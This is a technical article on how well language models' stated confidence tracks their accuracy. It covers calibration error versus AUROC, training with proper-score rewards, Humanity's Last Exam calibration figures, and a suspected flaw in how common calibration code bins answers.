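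The study is limited to small models from one family, and its matched questions cover only 10 of the 30 combinations. Calibrating each combination separately also inflates the resolution. If a signal carries no information, calibration turns it into the combination's accuracy, so the pooled results gain resolution from differences in difficulty between question sets. Two equally large sets with accuracies of 10% and 46% would produce a resolution of 0.032 this way, as much as stated confidence has in the table. There is some sign that this happened. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from only 0.09 before calibration to 0.83 afterwards, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

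Stated confidence also changed with the wording of the request. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of the five labels, and decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. The rank correlations between these three versions were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

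*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, mostly ranked answers better than agreement among samples did. The tests covered three open models that write out long chains of reasoning, on 17 sets of questions.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
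|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining stated confidence and agreement over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. On law questions and competition mathematics, however, agreement did better than stated confidence. Del and colleagues reported AUROC rather than ECE because neither signal is on a reliable probability scale. With two samples, for example, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1.

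### High AUROC with high calibration error

Xie and colleagues found the opposite pattern to that of Ghosh and colleagues. They tested five open models on seven tasks, using token probabilities. The models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, and their average ECEs from 0.111 to 0.256. On one set of trivia questions, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411.

The models' stated confidence tended to be near 0 where they were often wrong and near 1 where their accuracy was above a certain level. These models resemble Forecaster 3, except that their confidences are too extreme instead of too cautious. A recalibration function could correct much of this.

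In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report a persistent trade-off between calibration and discrimination. They collected 347,496 answers from six reasoning models to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions, and trained many kinds of classifier to predict which answers were right.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
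|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.217 |
| The same, with added structure | 0.148 | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| Graph of reasoning steps | 0.175 | 0.656 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.307 |

No method is best on every measure, but this is weak evidence for a trade-off. The first two methods differ by 0.002 in AUROC, while the results for a single method typically varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between reasoning models. The second method is therefore about as good as any on both discrimination and calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also found that tuning a method for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. AUROC ignores calibration, so this is expected and doesn't mean that better discrimination requires worse calibration.

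### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If stated confidence is poor, one can train the model to state it better. A proper score is a natural choice of reward. One common version subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A model that learned this perfectly would state different numbers for questions with different chances of success, so its discrimination would improve along with its calibration.

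Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and found that its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning only adjusts behaviour that the model tries, and it adjusts the use of each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. The model therefore moved between a few high values it already used, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy.

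To fix this, they add a round of supervised training beforehand. They sample 50 answers per question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the share that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% were right, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. They balance the training set so that every target value is equally common. The table gives averages over eight mathematical benchmarks, which resemble the training data, and eight general ones, which don't.

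| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On general questions, the supervised stage nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC, so a developer who tracked only ECE would have missed the drop in AUROC. The reward alone raised AUROC on these benchmarks, despite the flat curve during training. Combining the two was best throughout, and the supervised stage also improved both measures for four other training methods.

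Xie and colleagues compared three ways of further training Qwen3 4B on the same data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO lowered ECE but made discrimination worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. When an overconfident model gets more answers right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks, even if it has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. The supervised model improved on both ECE and discrimination, but its training data covered all seven test tasks, so this doesn't show how it would do on new ones.

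*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also found that training on proper scores substantially improved both calibration and discrimination, this time in models that had been underconfident. Platt scaling improved calibration almost as much as training did but didn't change discrimination. Telling the models to assume a base rate of 0.5 slightly improved calibration but worsened discrimination.

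### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for language models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and the leaderboard lists each model's root-mean-square calibration error beside its accuracy.

Like ECE, this error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. A model that always states 95% therefore scores at least 85 when its accuracy is 10% and at least 40 when its accuracy is 55%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, so although the error more than halves, the stated confidence remains useless for finding the wrong answers.

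The table shows five entries from the current leaderboard. The last column gives a single confidence that would produce the same error if the model stated it for every question.

| Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Constant confidence with that error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 54.8 | 39 | 93.8 |
| 46.5 | 20 | 66.5 |
| 46.4 | 51 | 97.4 |
| 20.3 | 34 | 54.3 |
| 2.7 | 89 | 91.7 |

The second and third models have almost the same accuracy, so the difference between their calibration errors, 20 and 51, must come from their stated confidences. Someone who treats those confidences as probabilities of being right would be misled much less by the second model. The calibration errors don't show whether either model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The leader's calibration error is almost twice the second model's, but the leader could still be better at giving its wrong answers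 lower confidence than its right ones.

Higher accuracy alone can explain much of the improvement over time. If a model always stated 93% confidence, its calibration error would fall from about 90 to about 38 as its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 54.8%. The second and fourth models have errors well below what a constant 93% would produce, so they must be stating lower confidence.

The choice of questions also made early models look worse. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions. Even a calibrated forecaster looks overconfident on cases selected because the forecaster got them wrong. Scale Labs describes the early calibration errors, which were above 80, as strong evidence of confabulation. The models were overconfident on these questions, but the figures are weaker evidence about their calibration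 on ordinary ones.

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes a model with a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. The model was underconfident in every bin, so its ECE equalled the gap between these two figures, 0.214, with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with equal-mass bins. The model's documentation, however, seems to warn of overconfidence.

In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025), Han, Lee and colleagues examined why o3 had a much lower error than earlier models. They also replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100.

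| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

Random numbers had a lower calibration error than the stated confidences of three of the four models, and a slightly higher one than o3's. They contain no information about which answers are right, but they average 50%, which is closer to these low accuracies than confidences of 77% or 96% are. Han and colleagues concluded that stating lower confidences is enough to reduce the error on a test this hard, and they saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy in the calibration curves.

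### How the code forms its bins

Papers describe the bins of this measure differently. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins of equal width. Scale Labs uses code that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2022, with its default settings. A version of that code in the software library pytorch-ood sorts the answers by confidence, puts 100 in each bin and adds any left over to the last one (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* credits Hendrycks's original). *AugMix* (2019) describes an earlier use of the same measure, also with 100 predictions in each bin.

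The code then adds up the squared gaps for every bin except the last. This leaves out the 100 to 199 most confident answers, although the code still counts them in the total it divides by. With 2,500 answers and a constant gap of 85 points, the result is 85 × √0.96, or about 83.

The figures from Han and colleagues suggest that the code behind the leaderboard does the same. For o1, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 85 points, but the reported calibration error is 83. An error calculated over all the answers can't be smaller than the gap. The error is also smaller than the gap for o3-mini (80 against 82.6) and o4-mini (57 against 58.9), and rounding can't account for the differences. The result for random confidences also fits. With o1's accuracy of 8%, they should give an error of about 51 if every answer counts and between 44 and 48 if the top bin is missing. The reported figure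 is 45.

An omission of two or three points doesn't change the overall result on a test with 2,500 questions, but it could matter more on a small one. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 problems in theoretical computer science, uses the released code with bins of 40. This produces nine bins, with 78 answers in the last. If the code skips that bin, the calibration error excludes the most confident fifth of the answers, where overconfidence does the most harm.

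With bins of 100 answers, sampling noise alone would also give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 5 if its confidences were near 50%. Models tend to state round numbers, so the code may split several hundred answers with a confidence of 95% among different bins, whose accuracies then differ only by chance or because of the order of the questions. These effects don't explain errors of 20 or 50, but they would make it hard to rank models with errors below 10.

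### Choosing answers to review and reading a number at face value

Suppose a team can check only a fifth of a model's answers. It wants the least confident fifth to contain as many mistakes as possible, and only the order of the confidences affects that. So AUROC is more relevant than calibration error, and recalibration doesn't help.

Grimbly's study shows this on a practical task in which seven models answered exam questions in African languages and could pass on the ones they were least sure of. On average, they could answer 7.6% of the questions while keeping their error rate no higher than in English. Platt scaling cut the ECE of their token probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share they could answer barely changed, at 7.5%. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered 50.8%.

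AUROC is an imperfect guide even for this purpose, because the share in Grimbly's study depends on the few most confident answers. AUROC also varies with question difficulty. The models' AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions.

Calibration matters when someone has to choose a threshold in advance. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3 4B look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions with look-ups from 25% to 31%, because few confidences fell between those values. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the threshold could be used to control how often the model looked things up. At similar look-up rates, the two models' accuracy improved by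 about the same amount, with the original gaining 7.9 percentage points from look-ups on 21.5% of questions and the trained model gaining 8.3 points from look-ups on 19.4%.

Calibration matters most to a person who sees one answer with "90%" next to it. That person has no other answers to compare it with, so the number is useful only if about 90% of such answers are right. But calibration on one set of questions doesn't guarantee calibration on another. With the same prompt, o3 was overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, where it stated a mean confidence of 55% and was right 20% of the time, and underconfident on simple arithmetic problems, where it stated 84% and was right 97% of the time. Asking it to explain its confidence cut its calibration error on the arithmetic problems from 24 to 9, with almost no change in accuracy.
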